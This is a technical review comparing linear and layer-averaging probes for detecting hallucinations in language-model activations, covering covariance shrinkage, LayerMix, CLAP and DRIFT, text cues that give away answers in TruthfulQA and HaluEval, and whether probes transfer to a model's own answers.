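Shrinkage discriminant analysis is a covariance-corrected mass-mean probe that allows for a poor estimate of the covariance. The estimate is poor here because a TruthfulQA training set has only about 3,300 examples, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's activations. Shrinkage replaces the estimate $S$ with a compromise,

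$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\, v I,$$

where $v$ is the average variance of the coordinates and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$ the probe makes the full correction, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain mass-mean probe again. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the plain direction (1, 0) had an AUROC of 0.90 and the fully corrected direction (1, −0.8) had 0.98. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives (1, −0.4) and an AUROC of 0.96. That is a loss when the covariance is known exactly, as it is in the example, but a noisy estimate can make the full correction much worse than the compromise.

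Logistic regression skips the covariance and fits its weights to the individual examples. The penalised version minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|w|^2 + C \sum_i \text{loss}_i,$$

so a small $C$ means a strong penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues used $C = 0.001$. If the penalty is extremely strong, the weights are tiny and every predicted probability stays close to $q$, the share of hallucinated examples. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

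$$w = C\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i \approx C\,n\,q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the mean shift and $n$ is the number of examples. The most heavily penalised logistic regression is thus a mass-mean probe, and relaxing the penalty lets it correct for covariance little by little.

This makes it closely related to shrinkage discriminant analysis, which matters when explaining the remaining 0.032 gap between them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the activations are not normally distributed, or that the penalty selects useful features. A simpler possibility is that the two probes shrink by different amounts. The shrinkage method they cite chooses $\lambda$ to estimate the covariance accurately, whereas $C = 0.001$ gave the best AUROC in a search over penalties.

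The benefit of the penalty is a little uncertain, because an appendix gives the unpenalised regression 0.950 instead of 0.928. Two other results make a real benefit more likely. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty from $C = 1$ to $C = 0.001$ raised the AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Rathmayr and colleagues, whose unrestrained probes memorised their training data, found that either tuning the penalty or compressing the activations to 512 numbers was enough to prevent this, and that tuning the penalty worked marginally better.

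### How the 78% and 73% arise

Lee and colleagues state that the mean shift recovers 78% of the performance above chance, and that shrinkage discriminant analysis closes about 73% of the gap between the mass-mean probe and the best one:

$$\frac{0.834-0.5}{0.928-0.5} = 0.78, \qquad \frac{0.920-0.834}{0.952-0.834} = 0.73.$$

The 78% uses the unpenalised regression as its reference. With the best probe as the reference, it falls to 74%.

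Expressing one AUROC as a percentage of another also makes the weaker probe look closer to the best one than it is, because AUROC has less room to rise as it approaches 1. The mass-mean probe makes about three and a half times as many ranking errors as the best probe (16.6% of factual–hallucinated pairs against 4.8%). If the scores are roughly normal, the two AUROCs correspond to class averages 1.37 and 2.35 standard deviations apart, so the mean shift alone achieves 58% of the best probe's separation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a signal "overwhelmingly dominated by a single mean-shift component."

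### What removing the mean shift can show

The paper's other main argument for that description is that removing the mean shift from the activations lowers the AUROC to 0.499. But a linear probe would fall to chance in the same way on any data with two classes, so this result is not strong evidence that the signal lies along one direction.

The reason is the theorem from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) discussed earlier. For any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss on a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the predictor gives that average a single score, and a constant predictor could give the same score to every activation. No linear predictor can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant.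 *LEACE* also shows that projecting out the difference between two class averages always makes them equal, which meets the theorem's condition.

Lee and colleagues computed the mean shift separately within each training fold to avoid an artefact. This doesn't help, because the new probe then trains on data whose class averages are exactly equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic regression fitted to its optimum on such data gives every training example the same score, so its training AUROC is exactly 0.5. If its weights are all zero, it gives every test example the same score too. The nine reported values run from 0.490 to 0.506, and small numerical differences in the fitting could account for the spread.

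A signal that needs more than one direction would pass the same test. Suppose true answers have the activation (0, 0), half the false answers have (2, 0), and the other half have (0, 2). The class averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Removing the part of each activation along (1, 1) leaves the true answers at (0, 0) and moves the false ones to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are now equal and a fitted logistic regression is useless, but distance from (0, 0) still separates true from false perfectly.

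Even a linear score can sometimes separate true answers from false ones better than chance when the two classes have equal averages. If true answers always score 0, and false ones score 1 two thirds of the time and −2 the rest, both classes average 0, yet a false answer scores higher than a true one in two thirds of pairs. He et al. make the general point that AUROC depends on how examples rank, while the theorem is about expected loss.

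### How many directions the probes need

The paper has several other results that are evidence about how many directions matter, and the most direct is the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. If the signal and the noise that hides it both lay along the mean shift, no other linear probe could do better than the mean-shift probe.

Adding four more directions to the mean shift raised the AUROC to 0.891. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which picks directions by how strongly they vary together with the labels, reached 0.910 with two directions and 0.941 with the same total of five. Its first direction is the mean shift $\delta$. The later ones let it correct for covariance, because together the directions span $\delta$, $\Sigma\delta$, $\Sigma^2\delta$ and so on. In the two-coordinate example, $\delta$ is (2, 0) and $\Sigma\delta$ is (2.5, 2), so any direction in the plane is a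 combination of these two, including the ideal (1, −0.8).

Five PLS-DA directions close 91% of the gap, by the same calculation that gave 73% for shrinkage discriminant analysis. A few well-chosen dimensions therefore seem to be nearly enough, although Lee and colleagues argue that the signal beyond the mean shift requires shrinkage in many dimensions. With 200 or fewer labelled examples, PLS-DA with three directions beat the penalised regression, but the regression did better with 500.

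A poor choice of directions lowers the score much more. On TruthfulQA, the five directions of greatest variance scored 0.795, compared with 0.926 for five PLS-DA directions. The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the variance in these activations, so a method that doesn't use the labels can easily miss it.

The signal is also spread over many coordinates. A hundred random coordinates reached 0.840, slightly more than the mass-mean direction, which uses all of them. This makes sense if the mass-mean probe is weak because it fails to cancel noise rather than because it is missing information.

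A small neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the penalised regression in all nine combinations. This is good evidence that a linear probe suffices on these datasets, but it does not show that removing the mean shift removes all the information. In the example with two kinds of false answer, a linear probe separates the original activations perfectly, so a network cannot do better, yet plenty of information remains after the mean shift is removed.

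The spread within each class is more relevant. On TruthfulQA, the 20 largest variances of the factual examples correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with those of the hallucinated ones. Two distinct kinds of false answer would add variance to the hallucinated class, so these correlations make a large effect of this sort unlikely. A small effect could go unnoticed, as the mean shift itself would. The paper does not report training the neural network on the activations after the removal, which would have been a simple test.

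### LayerMix

The best layer differed between models, from layers 12 to 14 in Llama to layer 18 in Qwen, and its neighbours scored nearly as well. LayerMix uses this by averaging the probes from a few good layers:

1. At every layer, train a penalised logistic regression and measure its AUROC by cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest AUROC.
3. Train a probe at each of these layers on all the training data, and average the five probabilities:

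$$\hat p = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell} \sigma(w_\ell \cdot x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The selected layers usually form a block. For Qwen on TruthfulQA they were layers 17 to 21.

LayerMix uses a separate direction for each of its five layers and weights the layers equally for every answer, whereas CLAP learns weights that depend on the answer. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, LayerMix has about 20,000 parameters and CLAP about a million. Once the activations are available, scoring all the layers takes around 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, and training the final probes takes another five seconds.

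| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

LayerMix leads the best single layer by only 0.002, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations. Lee and colleagues present the main benefit as practical. The best layer in the table was identified after the results were known, and LayerMix matches it without needing that information.

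That is an advantage over a fixed rule such as "use the middle layer", which lowers the score by 0.013. It is less of an advantage over choosing a layer by validation, because the first step of LayerMix already ranks the layers using only training data, and someone could just use the top one. The paper's comparison of different numbers of layers treats this option as identical to the best layer in hindsight and gives it 0.952. Three layers also scored 0.952, seven scored 0.953 and ten scored 0.952, so averaging adds very little. The penalty matters far more, adding 0.022 at the best layer on the instruction-tuned models, where LayerMix added a further 0.003.

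How the layers are ranked matters more than how many are averaged. Lee and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, which selected scattered layers and lowered the average AUROC to 0.943. Bürger and colleagues chose a layer using a variance ratio that measures something similar, so this result is another reason to prefer validation accuracy.

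### Why the comparison with CLAP is not quite fair

LayerMix beat CLAP in all nine combinations. Both used the same saved activations from the same layers, but the conditions favoured LayerMix in several ways.

CLAP was designed for live generation, but Lee and colleagues tested it on answers given to the models as input rather than on answers they generated. They acknowledge this and do not dispute CLAP's published results. They also used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for the linear probes. CLAP therefore trained on two thirds of the examples and LayerMix on four fifths, or about 2,760 and 3,310 answers on TruthfulQA. The smaller training set should hurt CLAP, which has a million weights, more than it would hurt a heavily penalised linear probe.

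The scores are consistent with CLAP having too few training examples. It trails LayerMix by 0.046 on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset, by 0.022 on FaithDial, and by 0.009 on HaluEval, the largest. But the three datasets differ in many ways besides size, so the scores don't prove that CLAP would catch up with more data.

Lee and colleagues may also have trained CLAP differently from the original. Suresh and colleagues describe training with binary cross-entropy and chose the learning rate for each dataset from five values. Lee and colleagues ran the published code with an additional contrastive loss, which pulls examples with the same label together, and an encoding of each layer's position. They searched over penalties for the linear probes but report no search over learning rates for CLAP.

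Lee and colleagues also joined the activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model and trained a penalised regression on them. It scored 0.870, which is worse than separate probes at each of those depths (0.910, 0.941 and 0.934), even though it had more information. In the CLAP paper's own tests, however, joining layers did slightly better than attention on questions like those in the training data. Some of the poor results for complex designs in this comparison may therefore come from how Lee and colleagues fitted them.

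So the 0.026 difference between LayerMix and CLAP is decent evidence that averaging a few linear probes is enough for paired examples of this kind, but weak evidence about how the two designs compare in general.

### Length, random labels and steering

Answer length does not explain the probes' scores. Ranking answers by word count gave AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, and removing the effect of length from the probes changed their AUROC by at most 0.003. However, prewritten true and false answers can also differ in other ways.

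Probes trained on random labels scored 0.500 ± 0.003. This shows that the cross-validation does not leak labels, but a random-label control cannot rule out confounds.

Lee and colleagues also give two weak arguments that the mean shift is not an artefact. The first is that the same pattern appears in all three models, but all three process the same answers, so a quirk in the wording would show up in each of them. The second is that removing the mean shift always leaves chance performance, but this would happen even if the shift came from such a quirk.

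The steering experiment is better evidence. Lee and colleagues added multiples of the mean shift at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model gave the correct TruthfulQA option the highest probability. Accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range of shifts. Ten random directions produced accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%, and the strongest mean shifts in opposite directions produced accuracies above and below that range. Steering with the logistic regression weights moved accuracy only between 32.5% and 33.0%, consistent with the earlier finding that good classifiers often steer badly.

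The paper defines the mean shift as pointing from factual to hallucinated, so adding a positive multiple of it should make answers worse. But the appendix describes a positive multiple as a move away from hallucination and reports that it raised accuracy. Most likely, Lee and colleagues reversed the direction for this experiment without changing the notation. Even if so, this is a pilot on one model and one dataset, as they say.

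All the supervised scores on TruthfulQA may be somewhat too high. Lee and colleagues balanced the folds by label but do not report keeping all the answers to a question in the same fold. TruthfulQA often lists several wordings of one misconception, so a probe can be trained on one wording and tested on another.

### Models up to 70 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues ran LayerMix on 25 models from five families. The table shows AUROCs for some of the instruction-tuned ones.

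| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Larger models mostly gave higher scores, although the paper claims they always did. On HaluEval, AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.968 between the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1 did not improve from 8B to 70B. The improvement was greatest on TruthfulQA, where general knowledge helps most. Larger models do contain more knowledge, but they may also represent differences in wording more clearly, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

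LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of the 75 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was small at every model size, at most 0.008 in these results.

### Directions that do not carry over between datasets

The mean shifts from different datasets were nearly at right angles. Their absolute cosine averaged 0.12 and ranged from 0.075 to 0.154, while two random directions would average about 0.013. As explained earlier, mass-mean directions with a small cosine can still permit some transfer, so Lee and colleagues also measured transfer. For Mistral-7B, they adapted probes from one dataset to another with 500 labelled examples from the new one. AUROC averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the full new dataset. The adapted probes' margin above chance was less than half that of the fully trained probes, though Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery.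 They give no baseline for a probe trained on the 500 examples alone, so the results don't show whether the original dataset contributed anything.

Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and computed a mean shift for each. The cosine between the two mean shifts was 0.85, about seven times the cosine between datasets. They conclude that quirks of the datasets are not the main cause of the difference.

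The test cannot support that conclusion, because both halves of TruthfulQA share a format, a source and a way of phrasing true and false answers. Even if the mean shift reflected only TruthfulQA's phrasing, the two halves would still give similar directions, and both would differ from HaluEval's. The 0.85 does show that the direction is stable across topics and that noise in the estimates does not explain the low cosines between datasets.

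### Failure on the model's own answers

The paper's most important result, reported under its limitations, is that the mean shift from paired examples did not transfer to answers the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer TruthfulQA, and 447 of its answers were factual and 370 hallucinated. On paired examples, the best layer's probe had an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the mean shift from those examples to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about 0.02. The cosine between the mean shift from the paired examples and the one computed from the model's own answers was −0.095.

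Both sets of answers respond to TruthfulQA questions, so a change of topic cannot be the cause, but TruthfulQA's writers wrote one set and the model wrote the other. The paired direction may detect how those writers phrase misconceptions, and a model may not phrase its own mistakes the same way. Alternatively, the direction may track what the model takes to be false. A model finds most of its own wrong answers plausible, so they could look true along such a direction, while many prewritten false answers would not. The prewritten answers are also the same for every model, whereas *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models make different mistakes even on facts they all know.

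The experiment doesn't rule out a usable signal in the model's own answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) trained probes on freely generated answers and reached AUROCs of about 0.91 on one benchmark, though none of their methods clearly beat chance on another. Directions learned from prewritten text can also work on a model's answers. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple true and false statements, helped identify a model's correct answers to trivia questions.

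Lee and colleagues transferred only the raw mean shift, not LayerMix or the penalised regression. They also do not report how well a probe trained on the model's own 817 answers would do, so it is unclear how much signal there was to find. The low cosine is less informative than it looks, because a direction estimated from so few answers is noisy, and noise pulls the cosine towards zero. The AUROC of 0.477 does not have this problem, because it uses a direction estimated from the much larger paired dataset.

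## When the text of the benchmark gives away the answer

Lee and colleagues found the mean shift in prewritten answers, but it failed on answers the model wrote itself, possibly because it reflected the wording of the prewritten ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that such cues in the text explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a few of those methods on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

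### How the answers get into the prompt

Four of the datasets supply prewritten answers: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of questions about legal cases. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the prompts for these contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, and their diagram shows each answer next to its label. But in their formulas, the model reads a question followed by a single answer. Lee and colleagues also gave the model one answer at a time. If the prompt includes a label, a probe could detect the label, but with one unlabelled answer it can exploit only regular differences in wording.

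The paper describes the answers in the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as written freely by a model. Human experts labelled the RAGTruth answers by whether a source text supports them, and an automatic judge labelled the HaluBench answers.

### A text score that needs the reference answer

To measure the effect of wording, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compute a score called TxtEmb, which doesn't use the model at all:

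$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that are common across the dataset. If all words had equal weight, "Marie Curie" and "Pierre Curie" would have a cosine of 0.5, because they share one of their two words.

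TxtEmb has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar score on the same dataset may be picking up phrasing rather than hallucination.

The formula as written cannot produce these numbers. It gives one score per pair, so the true and false answers to a question would always tie, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Comparing each answer with the reference would separate them almost by definition, since the reference matches itself perfectly and any other wording scores lower. The AUROC should then be close to 1 on every dataset where the correct answer is the reference, which doesn't fit the 0.69 on TruthfulQA either.

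Whatever the code computes, a score based on the reference answer uses information that a probe isn't given. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that someone could spot HaluEval's false answers from their wording alone.

### What a classifier can do with one answer

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) provides a much better test. Its classifier is a logistic regression that uses only six features of a single answer, without the question or a reference. The features are whether the answer opens with a negation, its number of negations, its amount of hedging, its number of words, its average token length, and how varied its vocabulary is. The classifier reaches AUROCs of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.715 on TruthfulQA. So Hussain and Kantarcioglu's suspicion about HaluEval is right, even though their own score doesn't establish it.

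Answer length largely reveals which answers in HaluEval are hallucinated. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers by following instructions, and a second step kept the more difficult ones. Filtering for difficulty evidently did not remove the length patterns in ChatGPT's writing.

On TruthfulQA the main cue is negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers, because the questions invite misconceptions and the right reply is often "No". A rule that uses only this feature has an AUROC of $0.5 + (0.25 - 0.06)/2 = 0.595$. This is higher than the 0.546 Lee and colleagues got from word count, though they used a different version of the dataset.

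Lin, Chua and Evans introduced the version with the 0.715 in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), and it was meant to be harder to game. They selected the false answers by hand to match the true ones in format and length where possible, but this left the negations and the hedging in place. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes a logistic regression's 0.731 on TruthfulQA pairs to differences in style between longer, hedged true answers and shorter, more assertive false ones.

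A mass-mean direction includes any textual cue that is more common in true answers than in false ones, or the reverse. If opening with a negation adds a vector $n$ to the activation, the difference between the true and false averages contains $(0.25 - 0.06)\,n = 0.19\,n$, where 0.25 and 0.06 are the fractions of true and false answers that open with a negation. This holds whether or not $n$ is related to truth. Li and colleagues computed their steering directions from TruthfulQA answers, so part of the shift they applied may have pushed the model towards replies that begin with "No".

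The same project tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn these cues. It used 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer hedges or opens with a negation and the true one is a bare assertion. After training on the original pairs, a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then removed pairs from TruthfulQA until the six features were almost useless for identifying the true answer (an AUROC of 0.528), which left 476 of 790 pairs. Training on those pairs raised the classifier's accuracy on the new questions to 45.0%. This is still below chance, so the smaller dataset probably contains cues that the six features don't capture.

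### Which earlier results this affects

Aiersilan's AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval answers look much less impressive given that six features of the text are enough to reach 0.973. Text cues could also explain why the spread of attention in the first layer did so well on these answers.

Lee and colleagues used HaluEval's dialogues instead, where length alone reached only 0.610. Their controls, including those in the appendices, cover length and random labels but not a classifier trained on the words of the answers. A length control is not enough, because on TruthfulQA the six features together are useful even though length alone is nearly useless.

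Still, these cues are too weak to account for most of the probes' success on TruthfulQA. If the scores are roughly normal, the cues' AUROC of 0.715 means that the average scores of true and false answers are 0.8 standard deviations apart, while the probes' 0.94 means they are 2.2 apart. A classifier that uses every word would probably close some of that gap, but its success would be harder to interpret. A pretrained classifier might identify false answers using information from pretraining, so its success would not prove that the wording gives the answer away.

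Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probes reached only 0.73 to 0.75 on TruthfulQA, barely more than the text-only classifiers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used one true and one false answer per question, whereas Lee and colleagues may have tested on rewordings of their training answers. This difference in test data may explain part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94.

This criticism mostly does not apply to Marks and Tegmark's balanced city statements, because none of the six features could separate the true statements from the false ones.

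### A perfect score for a difference of means

The table shows some of the scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A dash means that the paper gives no score.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | – |
| SAPLMA (one layer, last token) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
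| DRIFT (differences between layers) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Layers joined end to end | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Variance over ten sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope (no labels) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheck (no labels) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The difference-of-means method scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the mass-mean direction. Hussain and Kantarcioglu dismiss the method's perfect score on MedHallu as an artefact, because GPT-4 was given the reference answer when it wrote the pairs.

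They are right to distrust the score, but wording probably doesn't explain all of it. On MedHallu, TxtEmb reaches only 0.71 and the six features 0.821, and neither is close to perfect separation. It is harder to explain why the logistic regressions in the table scored only 0.55 to 0.57, since they took much the same activations as input and could have used the same direction. Either the methods received differently formatted prompts or something went wrong in the evaluation.

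This pattern would appear if the direction were mistakenly computed from the same examples it is used to score. Suppose the activations are pure noise, spread equally over $D$ coordinates, with $n$ examples in each class. The two classes are then about $\sqrt{2D/n}$ standard deviations apart along the difference of their means. The method joins four layers of 8,192 numbers, so $D$ is 32,768, and with 250 examples per class the distance is about 16 standard deviations. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, but even 500 directions would give an AUROC of 0.92 with no signal. The paper states that test examples were kept separate, which should prevent this.

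The logistic regressions also complicate the paper's main argument, because the probes often didn't pick up cues that were in the text. If text cues were as easy to read from the activations as Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest, SAPLMA should do very well on HaluEval, but it scores 0.54. On the legal questions, where TxtEmb reaches 0.89, the three probes score between 0.48 and 0.53.

In the most direct test, the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, which the paper attributes mostly to the loss of text cues. However, the paper gives three different values for DRIFT on the original HaluEval answers: 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in an appendix and 0.64 in a table of transfer scores. If 0.64 is the right baseline, the score hardly dropped. Predicting a model's own errors is also a different task from judging supplied answers, so a lower score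 would not be surprising even if text cues had played no part.

### What remains on HaluBench

SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 on HaluBench, and both averaged 0.879 over the twelve models. The tie is notable because SAPLMA is a logistic regression version of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, and DRIFT is a much newer design. The paper describes the methods that need no labels as near chance on this dataset, but several of them scored 0.62 to 0.68, clearly better than guessing though far below the supervised probes.

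HaluBench also contains text cues. One of the paper's diagrams shows TxtEmb scoring about 0.50 on freely written answers, but the results table lists 0.77. The probes therefore lead TxtEmb by about 0.14, rather than the 0.41 implied by the diagram.

DRIFT averages the activations over the answer's tokens at four depths between 60% and 85% of the model. For each of the six pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two vectors, their cosine and the length of the difference. A logistic regression then reads all 49,164 numbers. Leaving aside the cosines and lengths, its score can be rewritten as

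$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\cdot(h_b - h_a) = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell \cdot h_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell v_\ell = 0,$$

where $v_\ell$ adds up the weights of the pairs in which $\ell$ is the later layer and subtracts those in which it is the earlier one. So taking differences amounts to a linear probe on the joined activations with one restriction: the weights for the four layers must cancel. If a truth signal is already present at 60% depth and later layers only carry it forward, this probe cannot see it.

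Joining the activations end to end removes the restriction, and it worked at least as well. On TruthfulQA, it averaged 0.718 over the twelve models, compared with 0.669 for DRIFT, and scored higher for every model. On HaluBench, it averaged 0.883, compared with 0.879 for DRIFT. The joined version was at a slight disadvantage because it used only three of the four layers.

A single layer again did nearly as well as all four. Hussain and Kantarcioglu restricted DRIFT to one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and measured an AUROC on HaluBench of 0.741 at 20% depth and 0.898 at 85%, compared with 0.915 for all four layers. They cite Marks and Tegmark for the view that truth directions lie in the top third of a model, although Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40.

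### Two studies that disagree about RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their table lists 0.78 for the variance method and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. More importantly, Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset with logistic regression. They also cite earlier work in which SAPLMA scored 0.803, compared with 0.46 in the table above.

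The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 of their 500 responses, which is very few for a probe with 49,164 inputs. But their probes learned HaluBench from equally few responses, so the small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The choice of activations matters less. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged activations over the response's tokens at one layer just past the middle of the model. In their tests with 5,000 training responses, using the final layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. Using only the second-to-last token lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.70, which is still well above chance. DRIFT also averages over tokens, but it scored 0.47.

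A mismatch between responses and labels could explain the result better. RAGTruth's experts labelled responses from six older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, but not from Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't mention labelling any new responses. If they had Llama-3.3-70B write some, the old labels would not describe them, and every detector would score close to 0.5. If it read the original responses, the experiment did not test live generation by the probed model, and the task was essentially the one that Rathmayr and colleagues' probes handled well. In either case, 0.57 is not an upper limit on what can be detected from activations on RAGTruth.

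The higher scores are also somewhat inflated. Only 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain unsupported claims, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's, so a probe scores higher just by recognising which model wrote a response. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when it is computed separately for each writing model and then averaged, and to 0.881 when only responses of similar length are compared. Most of the signal remains after both checks. The probed models did worse when Rathmayr and colleagues asked them directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, though the researchers tried only one prompt.

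Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. The question-answering scores may overstate transfer, because length alone is almost enough to predict the label in that part of HaluEval. Length is also informative on RAGTruth's question answering, so a probe could have learned to use it there and done the same on HaluEval. The lower scores on dialogues and summaries are probably a fairer measure of how well the probes transfer.

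### Probes on a model's own answers

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes read responses by other models, whereas *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can detect the errors of the model it reads. Its method is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's method of the same name. It is a token attention probe, a small transformer that reads one layer. Three models answered questions from memory, one answer per question, and GPT-4o compared the answers with references. The table gives the AUROC from the question alone, then with the answer included.

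| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

The probe has not seen an answer when it produces the first number in each cell, so cues in the answer's wording cannot explain that number. This is good evidence that detection does not depend on prewritten text. The wording of the question could still reveal how hard it is, and Bhatnagar and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the questions to check.

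Adding the answer raises the AUROC by only about 0.04 on average, and length may contribute to that gain. GPT-4o had instructions to reject answers with extra information, so a correct but wordy answer could count as wrong. The scores are also slightly too high because each comes from the best layer for that model and dataset.

Bhatnagar and colleagues ran their transfer tests on Qwen with the layer fixed. A probe trained on one dataset mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on the others from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe transferred far less well, never scoring above 0.73 between datasets and often scoring near chance. But all four of Bhatnagar and colleagues' datasets ask for facts from memory, so signs of missing knowledge would be useful on each of them.

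The paper's figures on practical use are harder to accept. It reports that declining the least confident 20% of TriviaQA questions raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. But according to the paper's own label counts, Qwen answered only 56.7% of these questions correctly. At that rate, declining 20% of the questions could raise accuracy to at most 71%, even with a perfect detector.

Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their probe to catch errors caused by missing knowledge, but not reasoning errors or falsehoods the model learned from its training data. That fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that wrong answers based on recall were the hardest to detect.
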